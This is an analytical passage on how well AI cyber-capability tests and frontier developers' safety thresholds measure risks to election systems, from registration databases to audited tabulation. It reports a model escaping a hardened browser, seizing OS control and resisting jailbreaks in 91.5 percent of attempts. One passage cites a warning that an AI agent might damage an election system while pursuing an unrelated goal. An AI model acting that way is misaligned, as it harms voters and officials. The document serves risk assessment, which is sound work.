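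Bottlenecks matter because savings elsewhere in the chain achieve little. Suppose an intrusion into an office network takes 100 hours of skilled work, and 70 of those hours go into getting from the first machine to the database. An agent that cuts the 70 hours to 7 reduces the total to 37. Now suppose that an attack on an audited vote count takes the same 100 hours at a computer plus 900 hours of tampering with paper in many places. An agent that did all the computer work for free would save only a tenth of the total. (These hours are invented.)

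In early 2025, Rodriguez and colleagues tested a model that solved 11 of 50 challenges. That score is now out of date, but their criticism of other tests is more useful today. They found that evaluators paid a lot of attention to exploiting flaws and much less to avoiding detection and keeping access. An attacker who breaks into an election office months before the vote would need both of those neglected skills.

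The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, gives broader guidance in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). It advises developers to begin with a threat model, which describes how a particular attacker could use AI to cause a particular harm. The description covers the attacker's skills and resources, the weakness, the stages of the attack and the likely damage. Developers then link each threat to tests of the relevant abilities. The forum recommends using several kinds of evidence because one evaluation is unlikely to settle whether an AI model has crossed a threshold, but it acknowledges that nobody yet knows which combination is enough.

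A threat model for voter registration would also have to specify how long before the election the attack starts and whether polling places keep printed voter lists. Depending on these details, the same test score could mean a serious risk in one county and a small one in another.

The Frontier Model Forum notes that its members' frameworks mostly cover AI help for people with little skill and generally leave out highly skilled, well-resourced groups. That is a large gap for elections, because foreign states are behind several of the best-documented attacks. The forum plausibly suggests that such groups may gain less from AI at first, but even a modest gain could let a skilled team attack many more election offices at once.

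Neither method covers recovery in detail. The chance of lasting harm is roughly *a* × *s* × *u*, where *a* × *s* is the earlier estimate (access times success) and *u* is the chance that officials cannot undo the damage in time.

Suppose a better AI agent raises *a* × *s* from 0.1 to 0.3. If the attacker copies a voter list, nobody can undo it, so *u* is 1 and the chance of lasting harm rises from 10 to 30 percent. If the attacker alters the list months before the election, *u* might be 0.05, and the chance rises from 0.5 to 1.5 percent. If the attacker alters it in the last week before voting, *u* might be 0.5, and the chance rises from 5 to 15 percent. For a false winner in a contest with a sound risk-limiting audit, *u* is at most the risk limit. That limit is proven, but the other values of *u* are invented. Cyber tests measure *s* and part of *a*, but not *u*.

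### The developers' thresholds

OpenAI has two cyber capability levels that trigger safeguards. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a model reaches the lower level, High, if it removes existing obstacles to running cyber operations at scale. It could do this by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws useful in real operations. The upper level, Critical, requires similar abilities against hardened systems. OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at this level.

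OpenAI based that rating on public benchmarks, a private test and expert-led tests. It built the private test from 20 recently disclosed browser flaws to reduce contamination. While working on them, the model found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In the expert-led tests, the model broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

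At the Critical level, OpenAI requires safeguards against malicious users and against unauthorised actions by the model, during development and after release. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick its models into prohibited cyber work, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A persistent attacker can keep trying, so the remaining 8.5 percent would be worrying if refusals were the only safeguard, but OpenAI also monitors use and limits access.

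These levels come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and may soon change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a single cyber threshold. A model reaches it if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Google also sets earlier alert thresholds, which should warn it if a model might reach the main threshold before the next full assessment. If a model does reach it, Google considers how well the model's safeguards work and whether other public models already offer the same ability with weaker protection. Google acknowledges that these assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis", so outsiders cannot predict its decision from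 a benchmark score.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July has no cyber threshold. Two of its four thresholds cover different levels of help with chemical and biological weapons, and the other two cover misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings and automated research. Anthropic's separate Frontier Compliance Framework, published under a California transparency law, covers cyberattacks and assesses models in tiers.

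OpenAI's and Google's cyber thresholds don't mention elections, and neither do the thresholds in Anthropic's policy. Among the forum's members, Microsoft comes closest, because its High level includes help with highly disruptive attacks on critical infrastructure, which in the United States has included election systems since 2017.

The omission matters less than the choice of target. The thresholds mostly describe skills, and a model that can break into hardened systems is a danger to election offices whether or not a policy mentions them. But one of Meta's thresholds and OpenAI's Critical level refer to well-protected targets, so a model could threaten less protected election offices before it reaches either threshold.

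The thresholds also fit some election harms poorly. Anthropic's policy is about catastrophic risks, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". A week of confusion over who won a state would probably not qualify, even if it did lasting damage to trust. Google has another threshold for models that can substantially change people's beliefs in high-stakes contexts. This might cover persuasion during a campaign, but posting false totals on a hacked results page doesn't require a persuasive model.

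### Matching tests to components

| Component | Main barrier to an attacker | Most relevant tests | Protection that remains | Harm left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Network security and staff logins | Cyber ranges, web-application tests | Change logs, backups, provisional ballots | Copied data, delays, voters who give up |
| Pollbooks | Limited connections, short period of use | Cyber ranges, for connected pollbooks only | Printed pollbooks, provisional ballots | Long lines, voters who leave |
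| Ballot preparation | Separation from other networks | Ranges with a separated section, tests on compiled software | Machine tests before voting, hand check of paper | Delays, wrong printouts that voters miss |
| Tabulation | Physical access, then the paper ballots | Exploitation tests, for the scanner software only | Audit and full hand count | Cost and delay, or a wrong winner if the audit is weak |
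| Election-night reporting | Website security and capacity | Web-application tests, cyber ranges | Results tapes, memory drives, the canvass | Doubt about the result |
| Ballot secrecy | Shuffled or withheld records | No standard test | Checks before publication, merging of rare groups | Permanent exposure of votes |

The voter registration database has to stay connected, so it depends on network security. Web-application tests such as CVE-Bench resemble an attack through a public registration site, while the British cyber ranges measure what an agent can do from inside a network. Neither measures how well an agent can trick an employee into giving up a password, although the Frontier Model Forum lists such deception among the skills evaluators can test.

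**Pollbooks.** Cyber ranges are somewhat relevant to pollbooks that connect to an office network or the internet. If pollbooks exchange data only within the polling place, an outsider would first have to get near them. No cyber test applies directly to paper pollbooks, although the voter list in them comes from a database.

The British cyber range Cooling Tower is the closest match for ballot preparation, but mainly for offices that have failed to keep the election management system off other networks. Tests on compiled programs are relevant if someone obtains a copy of the software. Testing the machines before voting catches many errors, but not necessarily malicious software.

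Exploitation tests provide some evidence about how well a ballot scanner's software would resist an attack on tabulation. They do not measure how well locks and seals protect the scanner, which usually has no outside connection, or whether officials will count the paper ballots, which would contradict a false total. Those safeguards determine whether a false total stands.

For election-night reporting, web-application tests are a fairly good measure of the chance that someone could alter a results page, but a poor measure of the chance of an outage. Rodriguez and colleagues include traffic floods among their seven attacks, but a flood's success probably depends more on how much traffic the attacker can send than on a model's skill. Neither an altered page nor an outage changes the official totals.

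**Ballot secrecy.** If the election records are public, analysing them is a programming task and requires no intrusion. Springer's work on Georgia's ballots is better evidence of what AI agents can do in this area than any cyber-range or exploit score, because a commercial coding agent did most of the technical work.

### How far the pattern holds

The table suggests that cyber ranges and web-application tests are most informative about registration databases and public websites, and that current tests reveal little about certified totals where officials properly audit paper ballots.

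The break-ins at Australia's Medicare portal and the Illinois registration database support the part about public websites, because both came through one. But a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a higher chance of a break-in at a given office. For the networks that CISA's testers took over quickly, *s* may already be close to 1, so a better agent could hardly raise it. A better agent could still make each intrusion cheaper and let one group attack more offices. The cost method of Rodriguez and colleagues would measure this change, but a success rate on a single range would not.

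The claim about certified totals depends heavily on proper audits, and most states do not require risk-limiting audits. If a weak audit would miss a false outcome half the time, *u* is 0.5 instead of 0.05 or less, so the same improvement in an attacker's skill adds at least ten times as much risk. The attacker would still need access as well as skill.

Web-application tests are also directly relevant to the count of ballots that voters return through a web portal, because those ballots have no reliable paper record.

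Disruption and doubt are a separate problem because an attacker can cause them without changing any votes, and an audit can't repair them. Cyber tests offer some evidence about whether an agent could cause an outage or deface a web page, but none about how the public would react, which largely determines the harm.

People can doubt an election result without a successful attack, as happened in Antrim County, and someone with no technical skill can claim to have hacked a count. A model's low score on capability tests is therefore no assurance against this kind of harm. A high score could add to the harm even if the model never touches an election system, because such claims may become more believable as people hear about AI agents that solve the hardest government tests.

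### The dispute over how much AI changes

In April 2026, soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the Brennan Center argued that AI-assisted attacks differ from what election officials have prepared for "only in degree — not in kind". It cited security experts with access to the model, who said human researchers could have found the flaws it found. It also pointed to a decade of preparation. Most states now monitor their networks and require more than a password to log in to their registration databases. The federal government provided over $1 billion for election technology between 2018 and 2024, and a separate four-year programme gave states and local governments another $1 billion for cybersecurity. Above all, officials plan for some defences to fail.

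*Securing the Vote Against Autonomous AI*, a post on the Election Science newsletter, sounds more alarmed. It acknowledges that outsiders could hardly evaluate Mythos Preview at the time, but recommends assuming that hostile states had similar models and would use them during the midterm campaign.

Moira Whelan, who advises the democracy organisation CaraDem on technology, takes a more international view. In *AI Didn't Create the Election Infrastructure Problem. It Just Made It Urgent*, Whelan (2026) argues that years of concern about disinformation drew attention and money away from the computers that elections run on. She writes that most election authorities have little or no cybersecurity budget or staff of their own. She also warns that an AI agent might damage an election system while pursuing an unrelated goal, a threat the Brennan Center's April analysis did not consider.

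Whelan also criticises Anthropic's Project Glasswing because its roughly fifty early participants included no election authority or election technology company. She infers that this was due to a lack of commercial interest, though Anthropic had not explained its choice. She reports that a European Parliament committee has backed a draft report calling for election systems to count as critical infrastructure. That status could bring them money and oversight, but the report would not bind governments.

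The two sides agree on more than their headlines suggest. They all treat the underlying weaknesses as old and expect powerful hacking tools to spread beyond the companies that restrict them. The Brennan Center calls Mythos a "wake-up call" and, like Whelan, complains that election offices lack resources. It also wants Anthropic to extend its protections to election software, as does the Election Science post. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* starts from a similar premise. It describes a brief period in which AI may favour defenders, and lists underfunded maintenance among the problems to fix. (OpenAI provides AI tools for cyber defence, so it has an interest in that argument.)

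They disagree mainly about whether defences that coped with earlier attacks can cope with many more of them. A difference in degree can be enough to overwhelm an office. Suppose an office stops 99.9 percent of serious attempts. With 20 attempts a year, it can expect one successful break-in every 50 years. With 2,000 attempts a year, it can expect two a year, even if no single attempt is any better than before. (These rates are invented too.)

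This makes Whelan's case persuasive for registration databases and public websites, which face constant attempts and where data theft can't be undone. The Brennan Center has the better argument about votes on audited paper ballots, because each false outcome would still have to get past the audit. Whelan doesn't discuss paper ballots or audits, and her evidence doesn't show that a damaging attack is certain to come, as she claims. For example, she cites almost 70 reported cyberattacks on India's national elections, but that count could include many minor ones.

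Later events have not settled the matter. The quiet midterms fit the Brennan Center's view, but a data theft could still come to light. The FBI named no targets in its December warning, which fits the prediction of more frequent attacks.

The Brennan Center passes on a recommendation to turn on automatic updates, and the Election Science post urges officials and vendors to keep all software as current as possible. This advice works for websites and office computers but much less well for certified voting equipment, as Georgia's long delay illustrates. If Anthropic had admitted voting machine companies to Project Glasswing in April, the companies might have found serious flaws within weeks, but few counties could have installed certified repairs before November.
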